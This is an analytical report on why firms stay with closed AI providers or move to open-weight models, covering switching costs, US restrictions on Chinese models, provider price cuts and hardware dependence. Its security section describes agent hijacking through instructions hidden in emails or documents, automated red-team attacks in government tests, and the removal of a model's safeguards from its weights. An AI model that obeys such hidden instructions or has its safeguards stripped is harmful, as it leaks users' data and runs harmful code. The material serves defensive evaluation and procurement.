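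## What besides price keeps firms with a provider or drives them to leave?

In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Many buyers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that switching in such cases would have saved buyers worldwide $24.8 billion in 2025. The dollar figure is shaky, but neither price nor test scores can explain why these buyers chose closed models.

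### Where the $24.8 billion comes from

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's prices and daily token counts with scores on four benchmarks. For each week from June to August 2025, they counted a closed model as dominated if any open model beat it on both score and price. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67%. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

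Nagle and Yue then calculated what customers would have paid if all the work done by dominated models had gone to better open ones. Moving a billion tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, for example, would save $1,820. They repeated the calculation for each benchmark, choosing the replacement in turn by highest score, lowest price and best ratio of the two. Total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. To cover the whole market, they took Menlo Ventures' estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and projected it to $35.1 billion for the year. Applying the median reduction to that total gives savings of $24.8 billion.

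The result depends heavily on what the benchmarks measure. Only one of the four tests programming, and it uses competition problems, which have little in common with changing a large existing program. Later tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). (Z.ai is another name for Zhipu.)

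| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public problems from real software projects) | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| PortBench (unpublished programming tasks) | 41.7 | 60.7 |

GLM-5.2 is cheaper than Opus 4.8 and scores half a point higher on GPQA, so Opus 4.8 would count as dominated on that benchmark alone, although the gap is within the margin of error. But a firm that moved its programming to GLM-5.2 on that basis would have got worse results.

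Nagle and Yue also calculate the cost of prompt tokens without any discount for prompt caching. Caching cut Pegatron's Claude bill by 89%, so closed models may have cost agent operators much less than Nagle and Yue assume.

The projection to the whole market doesn't fit Anthropic's revenue. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic received about 62% of the spending on OpenRouter. If the $35.1 billion figure were right and spending grew steadily, buyers would have spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and a 62% share would have brought Anthropic about $6 billion. Its actual revenue was $1.4 billion. Either the market was much smaller or OpenRouter's customers buy very differently from everyone else, which is quite possible because OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that this bias makes their estimate conservative, since people who choose OpenRouter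 are unusually willing to try open models. That may be true of their estimate of how often buyers pass over open models, but it doesn't explain why the dollar figure is inconsistent with Anthropic's revenue.

Part of the saving has little to do with openness because, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge, some buyers could also have saved by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. They also ran the calculation in reverse, replacing each open model with the cheapest closed one of at least equal quality, and found that open models were saving their users only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion a year.

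They also found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones in July 2025, after adjusting for price and benchmark scores. This finding does not depend on the size of the market.

Since then, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has risen to 78%, so whatever held those buyers back did not last. It may have held back existing work more than new work. Closed models on OpenRouter processed 15 times as many tokens in November 2026 as a year earlier, which suggests that customers sent much of their new work to open models but left much of their existing work on closed ones. Businesses as a whole have shifted less towards open models. In Menlo's latest survey, open models account for 19% of use and 4% of spending, almost the same as their shares on OpenRouter when Nagle and Yue studied it (21% and 4%).

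### What holds firms in place

Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations, including switching costs, legal protection and loyalty to known brands, but did not test them. Other sources provide better evidence for some of these explanations than for others.

Firms adapt their prompts to one model. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Zhipu supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A firm that sends its old prompts to a new model may therefore underrate it. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's large customers still use its earlier models because they adopted them early and the models work well enough, and concluded that switching costs are rising.

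Agent software adds to the work of switching models. Liu and Han found that some models do much worse in one agent program than in another, so a firm that changes its model may also have to change its agent program. Providers' rules can also affect this software. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, to make its models harder to copy. Anthropic acknowledged that its measures might disrupt legitimate users. A program that shortens or rewrites its conversation history would have to follow this rule when using Claude, and might need to handle its history differently with another model.

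Many firms never choose a model, because they buy finished software whose seller has chosen one. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of large firms preferred an established supplier's product when one was available, citing trust, simple purchasing and a good fit with their existing systems. The most common chat assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells alongside its office programs, and a firm that gets its assistant this way has little use for a cheaper model.

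Committed-spend contracts can cancel the saving from a lower price. Suppose a firm has promised to spend $1 million a year with a cloud platform and has used $600,000. The next $400,000 of Claude bought through that platform costs it nothing extra, so a cheaper host saves it nothing until the contract ends. MIRI has suggested that such contracts keep some companies on expensive platforms, but did not measure how many. These contracts tie a firm to the platform more than to the model, since the big clouds also sell open models.

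Legal protection is also hard to measure. A large provider can promise in a contract to cover a customer's losses if something goes wrong. DeepSeek publishes its weights "as is" under the MIT licence, which excludes the maker's liability. A firm that runs these weights has nobody to claim against, though it could look for a host that offers some cover.

Lack of skilled staff is a better-documented reason to stay with a provider. Over a third of the firms that Wang and colleagues surveyed preferred closed models, and limited in-house AI talent was one of the main reasons. These firms also reported that the total costs of open and closed models were converging, but the survey was in January, before this year's cheapest open models came out. In an early 2025 survey of more than 700 technology leaders and developers, described in McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 45% named uncertainty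 about long-term support and updates as a barrier to using open-source AI.

Some firms stay with a provider because they are misinformed about open models. Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believed using an open model would reveal their data to competitors. Better information could quickly remove that obstacle, but even a well-informed firm would have to pay to rewrite its prompts.

### What drives firms to run models themselves

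Firms give data security as a reason both for leaving closed providers and for staying with them. In McKinsey's survey, security and compliance was the most common obstacle to open-source AI, named by 56%. Among leaders who preferred closed tools, 72% gave security, risk and control as a top reason. Trust in the large providers has also grown. About 80% of the firms surveyed by Wang and colleagues were comfortable using models hosted directly by the companies that make them, up from about 40% in March 2024.

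Other firms are not free to make that choice. A law, a regulator or a customer's contract may limit where their data can go or who can see it. If the data only has to stay in the country, a local host can meet the requirement. If no outside company may process it, the firm needs its own hardware. At Pegatron, that privacy cost about $2,170 per developer every 28 days, which is justified only if following the rule or protecting the secret is worth at least that much.

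Delay is another reason to leave a provider. SmartBear told Kulp that it expected faster responses from open models. Running a model on site avoids sending requests over the internet, but Jain found that it can still be slow on modest hardware. Sites without a reliable internet connection have less choice, because they cannot depend on a remote model.

Custom training matters most to firms that sell AI products, such as Harvey and Decagon. Wang and colleagues found that startups often use open models they have trained further, while large companies have moved away from custom training and rely on better prompts and routing.

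A fixed model version is valuable to anyone who has to test a model and then vouch for the results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. It warns that the same tests might give different results on Zhipu's API or another host's.

Firms also worry that their supplier will become a competitor. SmartBear said this was one reason it found open models attractive, since a lab that sells it a model could also release competing software. This has already happened to Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

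The table shows which of these motives require local deployment and which an open model from a hosting company could satisfy.

| Reason for leaving a closed model | Would a hosted open model be enough? |
|---|---|
| Data must stay in one country | Yes, if a host there offers the model |
| No outside company may process the data | No |
| The site has no reliable connection | No |
| The firm wants a model trained on its own data | Often, if a host will run it |
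| The model must not change | Only while the host keeps offering that version |
| The provider may become a competitor | Usually |

### What changes when a Chinese model runs at home

The best open models are Chinese, so a firm with any of these motives soon has to decide whether to use one. If it calls DeepSeek's own API, its prompts go to DeepSeek's machines. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security cited the possible transfer of sensitive information to China when it ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. If the firm runs downloaded weights on its own server, the prompts stay there, because the weights are files of numbers and cannot contact their maker. Nagle and Yue report that some organisations fear foreign agents could intercept even these prompts, and class this fear as a misconception.

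Running a model locally does not change what it learned in training. This is central to the case against Chinese models in a joint November report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which argue that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. They think models would be harder to trace than that equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

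The committees also accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly on copied American ones. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The committees' warning about licences matters more to buyers than this charge, which is serious but doesn't make the models less safe for a firm to run. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so a firm has to read the terms of each version before it upgrades.

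Supporters reply that restrictions would increase dependence on the large American providers. In July, 179 American founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. Li reports that they argued broad limits would raise costs for startups and leave them reliant on a few dominant suppliers, and that they asked for safeguards against specific risks instead. Li writes for *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in the matter, but in their report the House committees agree with the founders that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance.

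Some of the committees' examples also support a narrower policy than their language suggests. The committees describe an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping American firms from using DeepSeek would not have prevented those breaches, because attackers can download the weights too.

### Which restrictions apply now

As of mid-October, Zhou reported no comprehensive US restriction on the commercial use of Chinese models. Most of the measures in force or before Congress concern what governments buy.

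| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek | In force; published 20 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Use by the Department of Defense of models from ten Chinese companies, and of models derived from them | Proposed |
| China FIREWALL Act | Use by the federal government of Chinese models and software that relies on them | Introduced 1 October |
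| South Korean limits on DeepSeek | Government computers | In force since February 2025 |

The order on DeepSeek does not apply to private businesses, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), but it still affects firms that sell to the government. It covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). This appears to include an American company's software even if the model runs in the United States and no data reaches China. A 2025 order under the same law, against the software company Acronis, barred contractors from supplying Acronis products to the agencies it covered under new or modified contracts, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain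 Security Act* (2025) explains.

The Senate proposal goes further, because it defines derived models to include those that a company has trained further, compressed or merged with another. If it became law, a firm that built its own model on Qwen could not sell that model to the Department of Defense, even under a new name. Zhou expects such rules to discourage government suppliers and regulated firms from using Chinese models even where the law allows it.

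Washington can also put companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and Zhipu is already on it. The list controls what a company can receive, so it does not by itself forbid an American firm to run that company's published weights. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek, but that by June the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing is also weighing export restrictions, which could include open weights.

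A firm that wants to avoid this uncertainty can choose an American open model, as AT&T has done. More of these models are becoming available. Reflection AI, an American startup backed by Nvidia, released its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in early October.

### What security tests have found

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models, and the results have improved. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and that their censorship might pose risks to developers and consumers, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

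The main security weakness was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document. An agent that reads the text may follow the instructions and send out private data or run harmful code. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to this than leading American ones.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on it, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models tested, but not for as long as the American closed ones. The general claim that Chinese models are insecure is therefore out of date, though the closed models have still done better in CAISI's tests so far.

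After CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, some developers objected that unpublished tests such as PortBench disadvantage open models, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). CAISI replied that it had chosen its tests before seeing any V4-Pro results. Unpublished tests also help buyers, because a developer cannot train a model on the answers.

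How much a model's political bias matters depends on the task. SmartBear's head of AI, Fitz Nowlan, acknowledged to Kulp that models can carry their makers' biases but saw little risk in the technical tasks the company was testing, such as choosing which software tool to call. A firm that lets customers ask a Chinese model about history or current affairs has more reason to worry.

These results apply to the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested. A firm that compresses the model to 4 bits, as Pegatron did, should repeat the security tests as well as the quality tests.

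### The security work a firm takes on

Closed providers do much security work that customers never see. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their makers' extra protections switched on, including separate programs that screen requests in sensitive fields. GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards built in during training. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A firm that hosts the model has to add its own filters for prompts and replies if it wants more protection.

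A firm that runs open-weight models locally also has to check what it installs. Kulp reports that firms need to take extra care about where they download model files, to avoid malware. Because developers often adapt and rename models, the firm should also record which original model each one came from. Without that record, it could not tell a government customer whether its product contains DeepSeek.

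A provider's API rejects requests without a valid key, but a firm's own server does so only if someone configures it to. Without access control, an intruder could use the processors at the firm's expense or read confidential prompts. Someone with access to the weights could also remove the model's safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

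Firms can patch the software that serves an open-weight model, but they can't patch the model in the same way. When someone discovers a prompt that defeats a closed model's safeguards, the provider can block it for every customer at once. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, notes that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that are already in use. The firm has to filter out the attack or replace the model. If a bank uses one version for years so that its records stay consistent, that version's weaknesses remain.

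Agents need tighter limits than chat assistants because they can take actions. Some attacks succeeded against even the best models in CAISI's tests, so a firm cannot rely on the model to detect every hidden instruction. The firm can stop an agent that reads outside email from also sending files, or require a person to approve payments. It should also control outgoing traffic, because even Pegatron's local model wrote code that mistakenly used an outside proxy.

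Finally, the firm has to watch for misuse itself, because no provider is looking for suspicious patterns. It has to log who asked for what and have somebody review the logs. The logs will contain the same confidential material that the firm wanted to protect by running the model itself, so they need their own access rules and a deletion date. The half-time engineer in the earlier cost examples would have to do all this while keeping the server running.

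## How do the large providers respond to cheap open models?

A firm can benefit from open models without running them itself, because its provider may cut prices to keep it as a customer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made some of their models cheaper during 2026. Open models probably contributed most to the cuts on small models. Rivalry between the closed providers better explains the cuts on their top models, and falling costs made all the cuts easier to afford.

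### How an unused alternative lowers the price

The most a firm should pay for a closed model depends on how well off it would be with an open one:

**highest acceptable price = value with the closed model − (value with the open model − cost of the open model)**

Suppose three firms each use a closed model for one kind of work. An open model would cost each of them $10,000 a month, including switching costs spread over time. The other figures are also monthly.

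| Work | Value with closed model | Value with open model | Price charged until now | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | $30,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Drafting reports | $60,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Designing products | $200,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

The open model would leave the firm that drafts reports $35,000 better off, so the firm should pay at most $25,000 for the closed one. If each customer costs the provider $15,000 to serve, the provider earns more by halving this firm's price to $25,000 than by losing its business. The firm then saves $25,000 a month without changing models. The provider accepts losing the email-sorting firm, because a price of $12,000 would not cover the cost of serving it. It has no reason to cut the price for the firm that designs products.

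The threat to leave has to be credible. If switching added $10,000 a month to the second firm's costs, the firm would accept a price of $35,000. A firm that keeps its tests and prompts ready for a second model can therefore get a better deal even if it never uses that model.

Only a firm large enough to negotiate can get better terms on its own by threatening to switch to an open model. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with the economist Alex Smolin, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a simple price per token, without volume discounts. A small firm paying that price benefits from the threat only if many other customers could also leave. A firm with a committed-spend contract also has much less bargaining power until the contract ends.

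Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models limit what the leading laboratories can charge, because changing providers is only "a configuration change". But switching also requires firms to rewrite prompts and retest agents, so the limit is probably higher than this implies. The article also notes that competition among the laboratories already keeps prices down. Open models would matter more if that competition weakened, because they would limit how far the laboratories could raise prices together.

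### Which customers get the lower price

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin) studies one closed provider that competes with hosts selling an open model at cost. The closed model costs more to run but improves more when buyers adapt it to their own work. The provider can't see how much each buyer values AI, so it offers token bundles at different prices. Buyers can use both models, but only one for each task.

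Buyers who gain little from AI use only the open model. Those who gain the most use only the closed one, and the provider sells them as many tokens as it would if the open model didn't exist. For buyers in between, the provider has to offer a larger bundle of tokens than it would without the open model, just large enough that they have no reason to buy open-model tokens as well. The cheaper the open model, the larger this bundle must be. In the TSE interview, Smolin describes the result as lower prices for mid-range users.

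This theory helps explain why a provider might cut some prices and not others. It can't predict the size of the cuts in the real market, because it includes only one closed provider and so leaves out competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### When a developer opens or restricts its model

A developer can also respond by changing how open its own model is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice over two periods. In the first, an established developer supplies its model to a firm that builds an application. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model at a fixed low fee. The established developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how much to publish about its model.

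When a developer publishes more tools and information for its model, a firm can adapt that model more cheaply, but some of this material also helps the firm adapt a rival's model. By using the first model, the firm gains experience that is useful only with that model. It stays with the first model if this experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival's. The developer's best strategy depends on how quickly the firm learns.

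| Firm's learning | Developer's fee | Openness | Model used in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | The rival's |
| Moderate | High | Restricted | The established developer's |
| Strong | Low | Partial, but greater than with moderate learning | The established developer's |

A law requiring full openness leaves welfare unchanged in the first case and raises it in the second. In the third, it can lower welfare because the developer can no longer keep the customer and so has no reason to offer a low fee. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

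In the paper's illustrative example, where the strength of learning is 0.26, the law raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The firm's work on adapting the model falls by 42% in the first period and rises by 4% in the second, and total welfare falls by about 3%. But with the other values unchanged, the trap exists only when the strength of learning is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the paper's range. It can also disappear if the firm's experience helps with the rival's model. The trap is therefore a reason to study how developers would change their fees, but a weak argument against openness in general.

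In one extension, the rival must pay to enter the market, and the established developer can sometimes keep it out by restricting openness. Requiring full openness can then let the rival in. In the paper's example, this raises welfare when the cost of entry is moderate, but the higher fee can still reduce welfare when entry is cheap.

Closed providers could also sell copies of their models for customers to run themselves. Zhang, Shi and Tang find in *Cloud or On-Premise?* that this lowers a monopolist's profit if all users value each request equally, because the local copies take customers from its cloud service, though users as a whole are better off. But selling local copies can raise profit if users value requests very differently, because the provider can charge each group closer to what that group will pay.

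### What happened to prices in 2026

The table shows some of the main price changes at the three providers, in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Model | Change | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's top model at the time | Launched 23 April | About half as much for GPT-5.4 | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, small | Cut on 30 July | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mid-range | Cut on 30 July | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
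| GPT-5.6 Sol, top | Cut on 21 August for three months | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | Launched in August | Price of the previous version | About half |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Launched after Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reports the April price increase. VeitB announced the August cut on OpenAI's developer forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026), where another user listed the old and new prices. CCTV News' *部分美国人工智能公司下调大模型使用价格* (2026) reports Google's cut, which followed the higher price of Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

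These cuts also lower the cost of running agents, because cached input is priced as a percentage of normal input. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6, cached input costs 10% of the normal input price, and storing new text in the cache costs 125% (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent step in the earlier example, with 100,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and a reply of 1,000, fell from 1.85 cents to 0.37 cents with Luna. That is still about three times the 0.12 cents that the step costs with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash outside peak hours.

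These cuts also lengthen the time a firm's own server takes to pay for itself.

### Open models, lower costs or rival providers?

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* attributes the July price cuts to greater efficiency. According to Willison, OpenAI achieved this partly by using Sol to spread work more evenly across its servers and to find calculations it could do in advance or skip. OpenAI also expects lower prices to increase demand. Its *Building abundant intelligence* argues that cheaper models make more work worth doing, which brings in revenue for further investment.

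Lower costs alone are unlikely to explain the pattern of price cuts. Running servers more efficiently should reduce operating costs for the whole model family, but OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, Terra's by 20% and Sol's not at all. Luna, the small model, may have gained more from the improvements, but it also faced the most competition from cheap open models. Two weeks earlier, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut for its flagship software to counter both Claude and low-cost Chinese models.

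Customers also pressed for lower bills. Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) describes a wave of price cuts in June, as large companies and startups unhappy with rising costs turned to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) gives similar reasons for OpenAI's July cuts.

In the theory, a closed provider gives up the customers who value AI least, yet OpenAI cut prices most on its cheapest model. Lower costs could explain the difference. If the cost of serving each firm in the earlier example fell from $15,000 to $10,000, the provider could profitably sell to the email-sorting firm for $12,000. Matching the price set by competition from open models is worthwhile only if the provider's own costs are low enough.

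It is harder to tell whether open models prompted OpenAI to cut Terra's price. The new price is below the $3 and $15 that Moonshot charged for its open Kimi K3, according to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026). But Anthropic's closed Sonnet 4.6 cost the same as Kimi K3, so OpenAI undercut both an open and a closed rival.

Rivalry between closed providers is the most likely reason for the cuts to top models. OpenAI's discount brought GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same price as Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek charges $1.98 per million output tokens for V4-Pro outside peak hours, so cutting Sol's output price from $30 to $20 would not keep a customer who cared only about price. However, the matching prices don't prove that either company copied the other, and Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) names both Anthropic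 and Chinese models as competition.

Over a longer period, Du attributes almost all of the fall in token prices to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper processors. But the share attributed to software and design is whatever hardware costs do not explain, so it may also include lower profit margins. Du dates the shift to pricing driven by competition to May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 could not have started the shift, though it may have added to the pressure.

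Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) reports the view that OpenAI cut its prices to make the market harder to enter and to squeeze competitors that rent their processors and are not yet profitable. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and it offers no evidence of OpenAI's intentions. If such a strategy worked, the low prices might not last.

Xinhua also reports that Kimi K3's licence restricts large cloud companies from selling the model as a service. When fewer hosts compete to sell a model, its price is likely to stay higher, which gives closed providers less reason to cut theirs.

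### Better models, open releases and limits on copying

A provider can also keep customers by improving its model, which raises the most they will pay for it. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at the same price as Opus 4.8. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Opus 5 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators think American laboratories hold finished models in reserve to respond to such releases, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

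Some providers have released open models of their own. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google offers the Gemma family. Both include models small enough to run on modest hardware, so customers can use them for simple work while still paying for the leading closed models. Taboga compares this with Microsoft's support for Linux on its cloud platform, since in both cases a company can give away one part of a service and earn money from the rest.

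Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API, as Xu and colleagues note.

Closed providers are also trying to stop rivals from training models on their outputs. They now hide or summarise their models' reasoning and slow down accounts that appear to be copying outputs on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. No court has ruled on the accusation, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data for Kimi K3.

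Taboga argues that copying works less well for long tasks. Suppose a copied model has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the original would do. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once, and it may not have learned from the original's answers how to recover. It could still score well on short tests, so open models' scores may overstate how well they can replace closed ones in agents.

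Not all large providers have supported limits on Chinese models. On 24 July 2026, a coalition that included most American AI laboratories signed an open letter defending open weights. Even a provider that opposes a ban could gain from one, because the ban would remove some of its customers' cheapest alternatives. If the best remaining open model made the report-drafting work worth $35,000 instead of $45,000, the firm in the example would be willing to pay $35,000 for the closed model, up from $25,000.

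### How share prices reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices are another indication of which companies open models threaten. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, compared price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Investors reacted late to R1, which was released on 20 January 2025, so the comparison runs from the close of trading on 24 January to the close on 27 January. For Kimi K3, it runs from 15 to 17 July 2026.

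| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI, futures | Not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, futures | Not available | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not available | −35.1% |

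The market fell by similar amounts, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and the company reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer processors, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply.

Running the full Artificial Analysis test suite on Kimi K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Taboga concludes that investors saw Kimi K3 as another supplier at existing prices. Zhipu and MiniMax suffered the largest losses because they sold similar models and lacked the cloud platforms and other businesses that protect Alibaba and Google.

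These figures do not isolate the effect of either model, because both periods overlapped with earnings seasons and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in semiconductor shares. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades may move the price. Anthropic's futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, so there is little sign that investors expected Kimi K3 to harm Anthropic in particular.

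Share prices also reflect expected profits rather than what customers will pay, so a fall could mean that investors expect price cuts, lost customers or higher costs. Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in response to R1, but its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

### Why a firm's bill may still rise

Cheap open models have not reliably lowered the price of the best closed ones. OpenAI roughly doubled its price with GPT-5.5, more than a year after R1 came out. When it cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July, it left Sol's standard price unchanged and charged more for a faster version, according to IT之家. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8. A firm can pay much less if it accepts last year's quality, but may save nothing if it always wants the best model.

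A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower cost per task. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the Artificial Analysis tests with it cost only 29% less, partly because it produced so many output tokens. Taboga reports about 130 million, roughly twice the median for other models.

Agents increase token use far more. An agent's average request on OpenRouter contains about 25 times as many tokens as a person's. If a firm replaced each employee's request with one agent request, it would still pay about five times as much after an 80% price cut, before any discount for cached input. Reuters reports that the cost of completing a task has been rising even as token prices fall, and that companies are finding their bills harder to predict.

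## Does running your own model end dependence or move it to other suppliers?

A firm that runs its own model stops paying an AI provider for each token, but it still needs processors, servers, electricity, serving software and, sooner or later, a better model. Running its own model protects the work the firm already does, because nobody can raise the price of a model it has downloaded or take it away. For future work, the firm still depends on a chipmaker with few rivals and on model makers that have no obligation to keep releasing open-weight models. Firms that never run a model can get much of the same protection by making sure their software can switch between hosts and models.

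### Chips have fewer suppliers than models

The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes competition at each stage of the AI supply chain. The table shows its figures for the stages that matter most to a firm running its own model.

| What the firm needs | Suppliers | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Nvidia had 90% of the market | 2023 |
| Cloud services | Three companies had 74% of the world market | 2023 |
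| Language models | 47 developers, up from 9 in January 2024 | April 2026 |
| The best model at a given price | 8 developers, up from 2 three years earlier | 2026 |

The first two figures are three years old, and the cloud figure covers all cloud services, not just the rental of AI processors, which specialist companies also offer. The model figures include closed models. Even so, the contrast is large. A developer's lead in models lasts only a few months, according to the OECD, while chips involve high fixed costs, long development times and high switching costs. A firm that leaves a model provider to buy its own hardware therefore moves its spending to a less competitive market.

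Customers who pay by the token also depend on Nvidia, through the companies that run the models. But those companies can do more to reduce that dependence than a firm buying one server. Nusca (2026), in *It's official*, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia.

A firm that owns its processors deals with Nvidia only when it buys them, perhaps every three to five years, while a firm that rents is always exposed to changes in rental prices. At November's implied price, renting the four B200s in the GLM-5.2 example would cost about $27,400 a month, more than twice the figure used in that example.

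The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, citing Reuters. It is also looking at Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai, whose software helps assign work to processors. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and pressure to buy other products along with chips would mostly affect companies that buy chips in bulk.

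Serving software is a smaller worry because firms can choose among several free programs. When Meta published an open model in October, it listed seven programs that could run it, with versions tuned for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

### What a downloaded model secures

The maker of a downloaded model can't delete or change a firm's copy, or charge more for using it. The firm can also move the model from its own server to a rented one, or to a host that charges by the token.

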